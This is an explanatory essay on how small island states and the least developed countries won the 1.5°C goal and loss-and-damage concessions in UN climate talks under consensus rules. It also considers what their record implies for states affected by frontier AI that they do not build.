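# Small island states and the High Ambition Coalition in climate talks, and what their record implies for frontier AI rules

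## The states, the climate forum and the question for AI

Small island states and the least developed countries have small economies and emit very little greenhouse gas, so by ordinary measures they are among the weakest participants in the UN climate talks. They nevertheless obtained two things that richer states had resisted for years. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes the aim of pursuing efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, which is tighter than the 2°C limit that governments had worked with until then. In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage, the term for climate harm that emission cuts and adaptation have not prevented or cannot prevent, such as the loss of land to the sea despite a seawall. This record is relevant to regulating artificial intelligence because most states are in a similar position. Advanced AI may affect them a great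 deal, but they neither build it nor control the companies that do.

Affected states are those heavily exposed to a harm that they do little to cause and cannot stop alone. Capability holders are the states, and the companies based in them, that control the activity the rules would regulate. In climate, these are the large emitters; in AI, they are the developers of the most advanced models and their home governments. The line between the two groups can blur, as with Guyana, a low-lying coastal state that negotiates with the small islands but is also a fast-growing oil exporter.

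### Who the affected states are

The small islands negotiate through the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). The United Nations' *Bureau of the AOSIS* page dates the alliance's founding to 1990, during the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva, two years before the climate treaty. AOSIS's *Member States* lists 39 members: 16 in the Caribbean, 14 in the Pacific and 9 in a third group that runs from Cabo Verde to Singapore. Some members, such as Belize and Suriname, are low-lying countries on the mainland coast. Bolon (2018) notes in *1.5 to Stay Alive* that the alliance has no formal charter, budget or secretariat. It does have a small staff of advisers, and AOSIS's *About Us* lists a finance officer among them, which suggests that the alliance now has some money to manage.

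Small island developing states hold about 1 percent of the world's population, according to The Conversation. Bily (2023), in *Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*, gives 5 percent, but that would be some 400 million people, too many for a group whose most populous members have around 12 million each. The islands produce well under 1 percent of world emissions. But the climate treaty has 198 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025), so the 39 members of AOSIS make up almost a fifth of them.

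The least developed countries (LDCs) are poor states that the UN defines by income and by a measure of health and education. UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* lists 45 of them. The number falls as countries grow richer and leave the category; in 2023 VOA Africa gave it as 46. The LDCs have roughly one in seven of the world's people, far more than the islands, and produce a few percent of global emissions. Some states belong to both groups. Timor-Leste, which UNFCCC's *Negotiating Group Chairs and Coordinators* (2026) lists as chair of the LDC group in June 2026, is also a member of AOSIS. Together, the islands and the LDCs have well over a third of the seats, with states in both groups counted once.

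Most of these countries also belong to the Group of 77 and China (G77 and China), the umbrella group of developing countries at the UN. It dates from 1964, and the UNFCCC counted 135 members in 2014. They include Saudi Arabia and India as well as Vanuatu and the Maldives. The state that chairs the group often speaks for all its members, so an island government that wants more than the common position has to say so through AOSIS or on its own.

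The High Ambition Coalition is an informal alliance of rich and poor states that presses for stronger climate decisions. The Marshall Islands convened it in 2015. SPREP's *The key players* (2023), a factsheet from the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, credits the coalition with helping to secure the 1.5°C goal.

### How the climate talks decide

The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. Its parties meet each year in a Conference of the Parties (COP), where each state has one seat whatever its size. Most UN bodies make decisions by a set majority, but the UNFCCC has no such majority because its parties never agreed on a voting rule.

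Depledge (2024) traces how this came about in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*. The treaty required the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat had drafted ordinary rules modelled on those of earlier environmental treaties. Under draft rule 42, the parties would seek consensus and, if every effort failed, decide by a two-thirds vote. Members of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected to any vote on matters of substance. US lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests advised them, and passed notes to their delegations so openly during plenary meetings that the chair banned everyone without a government badge from the floor.

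The oil exporters feared that a two-thirds vote might adopt a protocol binding developed countries to emission targets, as AOSIS and Germany had each proposed in a draft. A second dispute, over finance, made the first harder to settle. The United States and France wanted financial decisions to require consensus, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including finance. Developing countries liked the idea, but it had no chance because donors would have lost every vote on finance.

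The parties have never resolved the impasse. A 1996 UNFCCC document records that the COP was applying its draft rules "with the exception of draft rule 42". Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that parties made the same exception at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. States that wanted to stop the islands' own proposal kept the COP from adopting a voting rule, so it decides by consensus by default.

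The Convention allows three-quarters of the parties to amend it, so they could in principle add a voting rule without consensus. Papua New Guinea, an AOSIS member, and Mexico proposed such an amendment in 2011, but two rounds of consultations produced too little support. One practical difficulty was that an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it, so the voting rule could have applied to some parties and not others.

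The parties also have not settled what consensus means. Better Climate Governance's *The Meaning of Consensus within the UNFCCC Rules of Procedure* (2021) finds no full definition in any UN document. The working understanding is general agreement without a vote or a formal objection. In practice, the president of the COP looks around the hall, announces that there are no objections, and brings down a gavel, so a good deal depends on which objections the president chooses to acknowledge.

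### What consensus gives a small state, and what it does not

The most obvious benefit is the power to object. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed a cover decision, which is the overarching political text of a COP, separate from its decisions on single agenda items. It was not adopted after two island states objected. One version left out fossil fuels, and a late revision added only a veiled reference to phasing them out, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31* (Ledua, 2026) reported the first objection. Vanuatu also objected formally, saying that the text did not adequately reflect international law, climate science or the needs of vulnerable communities, according to VBTC's *Vanuatu Formally Objects to COP31 Climate Decision*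 (2026).

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) shows that the EU and the UK also rejected the text, so the two island states did not bring it down alone. Nobody can say how the president would have ruled if only the islands had objected. The case does show that a country of some 40,000 people could refuse the text on the same formal terms as the EU. The refusal stopped a decision that the Marshall Islands thought too weak, but it did nothing to produce a stronger one.

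Large emitters and oil exporters have the same power and usually need a decision less. In 2018 the UN's scientific panel on climate change published a report on warming of 1.5°C, which the Paris conference had invited it to write. At COP24 in Katowice, Poland, that December, many governments wanted to "welcome" the report. Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused the word, which was enough to block the text. States that need the rules to change lose something each time talks end without a decision, so they can't object as freely as states that are content with the current rules.

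Some small states have concluded that they would do better without consensus. Four days before the Antalya text collapsed, Vanuatu's environment minister, Ralph Regenvanu, complained that a "small group of states" was holding back everyone else, by which he meant Russia and a bloc of about 20 developing countries that includes Saudi Arabia and India. The Straits Times' *At COP31, Vanuatu slams ‘small group of states’ blocking climate progress* (2026), which carried the interview, adds that Panama and others were pressing for majority voting. Vanuatu then used the same power its minister had criticised. This is not really inconsistent, since a government can dislike a rule and still use it while it lasts, but it shows that consensus both helps and hurts small states. The UN climate body has since announced reforms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Climate Body Unveils Reforms After COP31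 Talks Collapse* (2026).

If every party voted under the old draft's two-thirds rule, about 66 states acting together could stop a decision. The islands and the LDCs have more than 70 seats, so as a bloc they could still stop one, but they would need many allies to pass anything, and a single island could no longer hold up a text. They also do not reliably act as a bloc. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) describe members of both groups on each side of the fossil fuel dispute. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the EU's conduct in Antalya, and rely partly on unnamed sources, but a split is plausible in groups with such varied economies.

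A single country cannot always block a COP decision, although press reports often say it can. At COP16 in Cancún, Mexico, in 2010, Bolivia alone objected to the main agreements. The president, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that "consensus does not mean unanimity" and declared them adopted. A year earlier, in Copenhagen, objections from six countries had prevented the formal adoption of an accord. The threshold for blocking a decision seems to lie between one and six countries, and it depends on who objects and how willing the president is to overrule them. Large countries can be overruled too. In Doha in 2012, the president gavelled through an amendment while Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine, was plainly asking for the floor.

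To object to a decision, a state also needs delegates in the room. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, the presidency declared the final agreement adopted while the small island delegations were still outside. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, the lead negotiator for AOSIS, expressed confusion afterwards, but the decision stood. The Conversation, which recounts the episode, notes that money and visas often limit what island delegations can do at these meetings.

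### The question for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres, and only a few companies, most of them in the United States or China, can afford enough of it. A government elsewhere may have to deal with fraud, cyberattacks or lost jobs that involve models it had no part in building or approving. Its position resembles that of an atoll state facing other countries' emissions, although the harm from AI is harder to forecast than a rise in sea level.

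The all-affected principle, an idea from democratic theory, holds that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. It is appealing because people usually resent decisions that others make at their expense, but it is hard to apply. A large decision affects almost everyone to some degree, so someone has to judge which effects are significant. "A say" might also mean a hearing, a vote, or a power to refuse, which are very different things to ask of a capability holder.

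The climate talks satisfy the principle largely by accident, because every state gets an equal seat. Switzerland has the same seat as Tuvalu, though the sea threatens only Tuvalu. Bily sees a growing acceptance that small nations deserve representation according to the risk they face, whatever their population or economic power. The rules of procedure reflect this in at least one way: they reserve a place for small island developing states, because of their vulnerability, on the bureau, the committee that helps run each COP. But the islands' formal power comes mainly from the equality of states, which would have given them a fifth of the seats even if the sea had posed no danger to them.

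A few governments and the AI companies themselves set most of the rules for frontier AI, through national laws and company policies on testing and release, rather than in a forum comparable to the climate talks. The UN opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to all its members in 2026, but developers do not need its consent to train a model. The climate talks have a similar limit, since governments do not need a COP's consent to burn coal. The islands' seats gave them influence over the text of agreements, which did not amount to control over emissions. An affected state that wants similar influence over AI therefore needs to find out whether it can get a seat where the rules are made, and how much the capability holders would change their conduct if it did.

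## Three views of what affected states can achieve

Observers of the climate talks disagree about what the islands' record shows. Some think that small states with a seat in a forum open to every state can, with skill and patience, win rules that large states have to live with. Sceptics think that those who hold the capability decide what happens, and that the islands mostly won wording. Others accept that the islands had real influence but attribute it to features of the climate talks that AI may lack. Much of the scholarship behind these views is about climate or trade and predates any UN talks on AI, so its implications for frontier AI are partly inferred.

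### A seat can become a rule

During COP31, Ilana Seid, Palau's UN ambassador and the chair of AOSIS, said that one small island state has "little leverage" but that together "we can speak pretty loudly and pretty strongly". Delgado and Fraser (2026), in *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'*, also spoke to Tonga's prime minister, Fatafehi Fakafānua, who found the process frustrating but thought his country was better off with it than without it. Adelle Thomas, a climate expert from the Bahamas, told them that warming would be higher without the talks, but called the process a "long-term game" that moves more slowly than the damage does.

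António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, makes the same case for AI. In July 2026 he said that the new Global Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In November he argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. He noted that 111 of the countries at the July meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados hosted an AI safety summit with the UN that month, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often get no chance to give their view of rules that affect them. The Bahamas' innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, had asked in September for small island states to have a part in global AI initiatives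 from the start, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

These arguments are mostly about who ought to have a say, and they do not establish that having one gets results. The format of negotiations is part of how a weak state gets its way. *Low Power Pacific Contributions to Multilateral Diplomacy* (2005) points out that UN negotiations are hard to manage but more inclusive and transparent than talks between two governments, which gives delegates from weak states more openings. An island state negotiating alone with a large donor has to think about the aid it receives, but among almost 200 delegations it can find allies, and other governments can see how the donor treats it.

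If power determines outcomes, weak parties should lose negotiations, yet they sometimes do well. Political scientists call this the structuralist paradox. *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (Betzold 2010) assumes that outcomes depend largely on power but argues that weak parties can borrow it. Betzold studied AOSIS from 1990 to 1997 and concluded that the alliance shaped the talks far more than its members' own resources would predict. *Against all odds* (Floriánová 2019), a master's thesis on the loss and damage talks, explains Betzold's four sources of borrowed power. A weak state can use the process, mainly by forming coalitions and moving early, or the context, by appealing to norms that others accept. It can also persuade the stronger state that a concession serves that state's own interests, or get expertise and publicity from third parties such as campaign groups.

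Águeda Corneloup and Mol (2014), in *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations*, studied the run-up to the 2009 Copenhagen conference, where the islands had three core demands: a 1.5°C limit, money for adaptation and a legally binding outcome. Águeda Corneloup and Mol focused on leadership rather than borrowed power, and found that the islands relied especially on moral claims. They concluded that a surprisingly large part of the islands' agenda got into the Copenhagen Accord. How impressive this is depends on one's expectations, because the accord promised money but was not legally binding, and said only that a later review would consider 1.5°C. Betzold's study has the same difficulty, because a state can do much better than its size predicts and still not get most of what it asked for.

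This literature describes four mechanisms of influence: moral standing, scientific evidence, procedure and coalition.

A state has moral standing when it suffers badly from something it hardly caused. This helps in a negotiation when the state can tie its claim to a principle that richer governments have already accepted. Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024), in *The power of the "weak" and international organizations*, give two such principles from the climate talks: that polluters should pay, and that governments should act on serious risks before the science is certain. A government that applies "polluter pays" at home finds it awkward to refuse the principle abroad. The islands' own conduct also helps, since they framed their emission plans to fit the 1.5°C target they wanted others to adopt (Gurresø, *Understanding the Power Resources of Small Island States*, 2022). But moral standing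 only works on governments that mind looking bad. Floriánová also reports that a state under severe threat may accept a poor deal because it cannot wait for a better one.

Scientific evidence gives other governments something they can check. Small states cannot employ many experts, so AOSIS worked with non-profit organisations to build a shared pool of technical and legal advice. Gurresø, who worked on the loss and damage negotiations, describes how the islands used a report from the UN's climate science panel to help get a separate article on loss and damage into the Paris Agreement. The report, completed a year before the Paris conference, found that some losses were likely despite efforts to cut emissions and adapt. The islands did worse where they had no figures. In 2022 Gurresø argued that, because nobody had produced a concrete estimate of the need, rich states could too easily deflect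 requests for money by pointing to what they already paid.

A state with a seat in negotiations can use procedure to do more than object. In 1994 AOSIS submitted the first draft of a protocol to the climate treaty. Nauru had written the draft, which would have required industrialised countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005. Once a state submits a draft, other governments have to respond to it. China and India used this one as the basis for a negotiating proposal, and the United States, which wanted only to stabilise emissions, found its position harder to defend. Procedure has also helped small states at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Snidal and colleagues describe how St Lucia challenged a WTO rule that let only government officials attend hearings. It won the right to choose its own delegation, so small states can now bring outside experts.

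Coalitions let small states pool their votes and staff. A delegation of a few people cannot follow every meeting at a COP, but it can follow one topic and rely on its allies for the rest. A coalition also gives some protection, since a large state can put pressure on one island more easily than on 39. But coalitions get harder to hold together as the work grows. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012) notes that the climate talks took on more issues and negotiating groups, which affected the alliance's cohesion.

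Floriánová found that AOSIS used all of Betzold's strategies, and that any one of them hardly works without the others. The thesis relies on documents and two interviews, with Tuvalu's long-serving negotiator Ian Fry and an anonymous AOSIS consultant, who both had reason to think well of the alliance's methods. Still, the 1994 draft fits the finding, because this procedural move would have had little effect if only the islands had supported it.

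### Capability holders decide

The sceptical case starts from how unequal states are. By Snidal and colleagues' count, only six countries have at least a tenth of US economic output, and more than three-quarters have less than a hundredth. They believe that weak states have more options than most scholars allow, but they also describe older work on power that suggests they have fewer. Stephen Krasner observed in 1976 that a dominant state can offer access to its large market and withhold grants. Randall Stone argued in 2011 that strong states shape the formal and informal rules of international organisations. Robert Keohane described many such bodies as institutions "of the privileged, by the privileged, and all too often for the privileged", although he thought that strong states would dictate more directly without them.

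Richard Steinberg's work is the most relevant to the climate talks because it deals with the WTO, which also works by consensus. St Lucia has as much formal power there as the United States. Steinberg argued in 2002 that strong states get their way through threats and inducements outside the formal process. His main example is the end of a round of world trade talks in 1994, when the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement and join a new one. Every country could still object, but any that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to both markets, a loss few could withstand.

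These scholars were writing mainly about trade and lending. Applied to climate, their reasoning implies that large emitters accept a text when accepting it harms their interests less than refusing. The Paris Agreement's aim of "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C does not oblige any country to cut its emissions by a particular amount, so a large emitter could agree to it and carry on much as before. When a text does impose a burden, strong states weaken it or leave. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but they averaged a cut of about 5 percent, roughly a quarter of what AOSIS had asked for. Australia bargained for permission to increase its emissions by 8 percent. The United States, then the largest emitter, withdrew in 2001.

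This view usefully predicts that the more a concession would burden large states, the less of it the islands will get. If large states made a burdensome concession and then honoured it, that would be strong evidence against the view.

The United States has already said that it does not want the UN to make the rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told a UN debate in September 2025 that his government rejects efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also argued that central bodies could use safety as an excuse for tyrannical control, and that a focus on speculative risks entrenches the companies already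 ahead and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He offered those countries finance, technical volunteers and American-built infrastructure that they would own.

Krasner's account fits this offer well, since a strong state is offering something valuable outside any forum where the recipients could bargain together. It is not necessarily a bad offer, because some governments may prefer help with using AI to a say in how other countries regulate it. ITU reports that in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

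The American position also limits what moral standing and evidence can achieve, since they have little effect on a government that doubts the harm. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and puts climate "catastrophism" in the same category. But the administration has not ruled out all cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) adds that the administration had not yet decided how far to go.

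Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues against a single UN agency for AI because it would have to deal with too many different problems and the UN's divided members would push it toward conflicting goals. This objection is about whether the agency would work. It does not depend on believing that power decides every outcome, and small states could agree with it.

Third World Network makes a separate argument, that rich states use their island allies to divide developing countries. If that is right, the islands' support must be worth something, because rich states would have little reason to court allies who changed nothing. The group objects that the wrong governments benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the islands won only wording. An island government could reply that its interests differed from Saudi Arabia's long before European diplomats sought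 its support.

### Influence that depended on the climate talks

Floriánová concludes that the power AOSIS built is specific to climate change and cannot be generalised to other institutions or issues. The thesis draws on Calliari, Mysiak and Surminski (2019), who define issue-specific power as the relevant resources a party can use in a particular dispute. An island's negotiators may know the climate treaty better than anyone else in the room, and other delegations may see their country as the clearest victim of rising seas, but neither advantage would help much in a negotiation about testing AI models. Snidal and colleagues make the similar but broader point that one can call an actor weak only in relation to a particular aim and setting.

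Floriánová studied a single issue in a single forum, so the warning against generalising partly reflects the limits of what one case can prove. To test whether the case generalises, one has to identify the features of the climate talks that helped the islands and then look for them elsewhere. The research and the history of the talks suggest six such features.

| Condition | What it gave the islands | What would show that AI meets it |
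|---|---|---|
| A standing treaty | An agreed aim, preventing dangerous climate change, that they could hold other states to | A treaty on AI that the home states of frontier developers have joined |
| Repeated meetings | The chance to bring back a demand that had failed | A forum that meets on a fixed schedule and can take decisions |
| Measurable harm | Evidence that opponents could check, such as records of sea level | Agreed measures of damage, and ways to trace it to particular models or companies |
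| An identifiable group of victims | Moral standing that few other states could claim | States that are plainly more exposed than the capability holders are |
| One shared demand | A position that governments with varied economies could all defend | A single request that most affected states make in the same terms |
| Large states that wanted everyone's signature | Something to trade, namely their consent | Capability holders that lose something when small states stay out |

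Each condition supports some mechanisms more than others. Moral standing depends on identifiable victims, and scientific evidence depends on measurable harm. If AI meets only some of the conditions, affected states might still have some influence, but it would be narrower. St Lucia's success at the WTO required an organisation with rules to challenge, but not measured harm or a recognised group of victims.

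Some of the conditions were also missing when the islands began. In 1989, when there was no climate treaty, a group of small states met in Malé, the capital of the Maldives, and called for negotiations on one. AOSIS did not adopt 1.5°C as its demand until 2008. The lack of an AI treaty today therefore does not rule out influence later, if affected states can help bring one about. Repeated meetings also gave the islands time. Vanuatu proposed an insurance scheme to compensate islands for rising seas in 1991, and governments did not set up a formal mechanism on loss and damage until 2013. AI is changing so fast that a 22-year wait might do much more harm.

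Conditions can weaken too. The United States stayed away from COP31, as it had from COP30, so at least one very large emitter no longer seems to care much whether every country signs a climate agreement. The six conditions also come mostly from one case, so nobody can tell which of them the islands needed.

### Where the views part

Holders of the three views disagree on these questions:

- Did the islands' own arguments and tactics win each concession, or did large states give way because it cost them little?
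- How much did the High Ambition Coalition add to what the islands could have won alone, and did it serve them or their rich allies?
- Once the words were in the agreements, did large emitters and donors do anything they would not have done anyway?
- Which of the six conditions does AI meet, and which of the missing ones could affected states create?
- If a capability holder refuses to take part in a forum, does a seat there still give a small state any hold over it?

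## How the 1.5°C goal entered the Paris Agreement

When AOSIS adopted 1.5°C as its demand in 2008, most governments that had a temperature limit in mind were thinking of 2°C. The economist William Nordhaus had used 2°C as a rule of thumb in the 1970s, and the European Union endorsed it as a limit on warming in 1996. The climate treaty sets no temperature limit. It commits governments to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but doesn't define "dangerous", so a state could argue that 2°C was already dangerous for its own people.

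The difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming matters a good deal to atolls. Scientists who later advised the negotiators expected that 2°C would bring a very high risk of mass coral bleaching and a rise in sea level that might eventually exceed a metre. Reefs shelter many low islands from waves and support the fish that islanders eat. *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) says AOSIS asked for warming below 1.5°C by the end of the century. A target for 2100 allows temperatures to exceed 1.5°C for some decades and then fall, and most scenarios that meet the target assume this will happen.

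### Defeat in Copenhagen

AOSIS took its demand to the Copenhagen conference in December 2009 with the slogan "1.5 to Stay Alive". Climate Analytics (2018), a research institute that advises small island states, dates the slogan to that year. Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, asked on the alliance's behalf for warming to be kept "well below 1.5 degrees". According to Common Dreams (2015), more than 100 countries, including the African bloc, had backed the slogan by then. That figure comes from an opinion piece and is probably a loose count, but the islands, the LDCs and the rest of Africa together number close to 100.

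Two days into the conference, Tuvalu asked the COP to open formal talks on its draft of a new, legally binding protocol that would keep warming below 1.5°C. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed this, partly because a new protocol might have bound large developing countries as well as rich ones. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, kept pressing the proposal, and COP president Connie Hedegaard of Denmark suspended the session. Tuvalu got a lot of press attention, but the COP never negotiated its draft. The dispute also made clear that the G77 and China had no common position on how much warming to accept.

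Fewer than 30 governments, meeting separately, wrote the Copenhagen Accord. Grenada and the Maldives were among them, but the group settled on a 2°C limit and mentioned 1.5°C only as something to consider in a review by 2015. Tuvalu and five other countries then blocked the accord's adoption by the full COP. After 13 hours of debate, delegates agreed only to "take note" of it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). More than 140 countries declared their support for the accord over the following year, but the 2°C limit was not yet a COP decision.

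### A promise to reconsider

At Cancún in 2010, governments set out to turn the main points of the accord into formal decisions. This gave the islands leverage, because their objections would make 2°C much harder to adopt as an official goal. Fischlin (2016), in *A new science-policy interface*, recalls that governments agreed to pursue 2°C only if they also reviewed it periodically. Fischlin does not name the states that set this condition, but the islands had the most obvious interest in it. The first review was to run from 2013 to 2015. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), governments had to consider strengthening the goal, "including in relation to a temperature rise of 1.5 °C".

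The Cancún promise to consider 1.5°C was a modest win, but it strengthened the islands' position. Before Cancún, they had to persuade other governments to discuss 1.5°C at all. Afterwards, a government that wanted to avoid the subject had to argue against carrying out a decision it had accepted. Bolivia, which thought 2°C was far too high, rejected the whole package, and the conference president overruled it. The islands accepted the package, including its 2°C goal, and secured a review with a set date.

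The timing of the review helped the islands. In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to conclude a new treaty by 2015 and decided that the outcome of the review "shall" inform the negotiations. The islands were partly lucky, because nobody had set the 2015 deadline when they obtained the review.

### The Structured Expert Dialogue

In Doha in 2012, the COP set up the Structured Expert Dialogue to support the review. AOSIS later told other delegations that the dialogue had been its idea. In four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015, scientists gave presentations and delegates questioned them face to face. Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist, and Zou Ji of China facilitated the sessions.

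Seventy-three experts took part, 30 of them from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel. Fifty-three of the experts gave 60 presentations, and the other 20 joined the discussions. Delegates asked roughly 260 questions. Fischlin writes that the organisers wanted presentations to fill only about a third of the 34.5 hours available. The speakers ran over, but discussion still took more time than presentations.

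The format suited small delegations because an island government could send one well-prepared delegate to question the people who wrote the IPCC's reports. Delegates often cited a page and asked its author to confirm it, which put the passage on the record of the climate talks. Singapore, a member of AOSIS, used a question to establish that risks the IPCC rated as moderate worldwide were already catastrophic for some people in its region.

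Governments began with very different positions. At the first session, AOSIS asked for an assessment of the impacts at 1.5°C, while the EU's delegate said adaptation could manage the risks of warming between 1°C and 2°C.

The facilitators published ten messages in May 2015. Many governments had thought of 2°C as a "guardrail", a limit up to which everyone would be safe. The facilitators concluded that this idea was inadequate because many poor people and some ecosystems would still face very high risks at 2°C. They proposed treating 2°C as a "defence line", a maximum that governments should defend strictly while trying to stay below it. Experts in the dialogue also pointed out that any definition of "safe" involves a value judgement. Current warming can be unsafe for a village that already suffers severe damage.

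The facilitators were more cautious about 1.5°C. They wrote that the science was "less robust" than for 2°C and that the effects of the two levels were still hard to compare. A lower limit would reduce the risks to food production, coral reefs and coasts, but it would cost more and depend more on removing carbon dioxide from the air. They suggested that governments aim as far below 2°C as possible, and thought that the debate over 1.5°C might have to continue as more research appeared. *2C warming goal is a ‘defence line’, governments told*, Darby's story for the news site Climate Home, accordingly began with the advice to defend 2°C. Climate Analytics later wrote that the dialogue had found a significant difference in risk for small islands between the two levels, which is firmer than the facilitators' own message.

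The evidence on 1.5°C was thin partly because few researchers had studied it. IPCC authors had mostly compared a world 2°C warmer with one 4°C warmer. At an IPCC meeting in Yokohama, Japan, in March 2014, St Lucia asked for a line at 1.5°C on a chart of climate risks that already had lines at 2°C and 4°C. Several other islands, France and later Germany supported the request. Other governments objected that the line would amount to recommending a policy, and the panel approved the chart without any lines.

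### Resistance to the experts' findings

Governments met in Bonn in June 2015 to decide what to do with the facilitators' report. AOSIS wanted them to recommend a stronger goal and to use 1.5°C as the benchmark for judging the new treaty. The LDCs, Botswana and a group of Latin American countries also argued for 1.5°C. Chiew (2015), who covered the talks for Third World Network, describes in *2013-2015 review* how Saudi Arabia questioned the IPCC's methods and called the report the judgement of its two facilitators. China wanted only a procedural decision. Brazil was willing to discuss substance but wanted the text to mention how difficult 1.5°C would be.

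Rich countries were not the main obstacle at this stage. The EU, Norway, Switzerland and Japan wanted a substantive decision, and the United States wanted any decision to draw closely on the facilitators' summary. They did not necessarily support 1.5°C, but they were willing to let the findings go forward.

Delegates spent most of the second week arguing about procedure. In a later dispatch (2015), Chiew describes Saudi Arabia asking what mandate allowed a facilitator to put a paper on the screen, refusing to stay for an unscheduled extension, and requesting a break so that lawyers could discuss the meaning of the word "report". Saudi Arabia and China also refused to call the experts' report "final" or "factual", although governments had asked for a final factual report. India generally supported them. Leon Charles of Grenada, a small island state, co-chaired the talks, but this did little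 to overcome determined objections. The delegates finally agreed on two short paragraphs stating that they had begun to consider the report and would continue in Paris.

On 4 December, Climate Action Network's *Unstructured Indecision* (2015), a newsletter from a network of environmental groups, reported that the review of the 2°C goal had failed to reach a conclusion. Saudi Arabia had objected to the draft decision, which still had three options on whether to strengthen the goal to 1.5°C. The group that governments had set up to reconsider the goal therefore never recommended a new one.

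### Two weeks in Paris

Saleemul Huq, who spoke for the Climate Vulnerable Forum, counted 106 of the 195 countries as wanting 1.5°C when the Paris conference opened. The forum is an alliance that includes larger countries such as Bangladesh and the Philippines. Huq did not expect to win, and told the Guardian that "there is no democracy here" and that the goal was "not realistic" in these talks. BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*, which republished the interview, adds that the forum was about to break with the G77 by signing a declaration for 1.5°C. Christiana Figueres, the head of the UN climate secretariat, planned to sign it too. AOSIS was still asking for "well below 1.5 degrees" and a pathway of emission cuts to get there.

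By 9 December the draft treaty also contained three rival temperature goals: below 2°C, well below 2°C with some further effort towards 1.5°C, and below 1.5°C.

The French hosts signalled early that they were open to 1.5°C. The Narwhal's *Global Leaders Fight for New 1.5 Degrees Warming Target at COP21* reports that Laurent Fabius, France's foreign minister and the president of the COP, said at the opening that the agreement would need to keep warming below 2°C "or even 1.5C". On 6 December ministers took over the hardest subjects. One set of consultations covered ambition, including the long-term goals and the periodic review, according to Third World Network's *Paris Update No. 11* (2015). The question that had stalled in the review was now with politicians, who could trade it against other parts of the deal. The High Ambition Coalition, which announced itself in the second week, also demanded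 a reference to 1.5°C.

The COP adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December with a version of the middle option. The UNFCCC's list of conference documents gives the same date for the COP's text on the review, so the COP made no decision on the review until the day it adopted the goal the review was supposed to inform.

### What Article 2.1(a) commits governments to

Article 2.1(a), which DeSmog (2022) quotes in full, sets out the temperature goal. Governments aim at "holding the increase" in average world temperature since pre-industrial times to "well below 2°C". They also aim at "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C", because this "would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change".

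"Holding" describes a result. If the world warms by 2.1°C, governments have missed the goal however hard they tried. "Pursuing efforts" describes conduct, so governments could miss 1.5°C and still argue that they had made the effort. 2°C is therefore the firmer limit and 1.5°C the more ambitious aim. But "and" joins the two phrases, so a government cannot satisfy the article by planning for 1.9°C and making no effort to reach 1.5°C.

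This wording does not define "well below", set a date, or settle whether temperatures may pass 1.5°C and come down again. It also gives no probability of meeting the goal, although the emissions cuts needed depend on how certain governments want to be. In 2013 the EU's delegate explained that a 75 percent chance of staying under 2°C requires much lower concentrations of greenhouse gases than a 50 percent chance does.

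The article also does not assign any country a share of the cuts. Nine days after the conference, Maxine Burkett, a law professor at the University of Hawaiʻi, argued in the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* that the rest of the agreement does not support the 1.5°C aim. She called the mention of 1.5°C "palpable progress", but considered the goal "almost entirely illusory" because countries agreed only to aim for a global peak in emissions "as soon as possible" and a later balance between emissions and removals, rather than an end to fossil fuel emissions.

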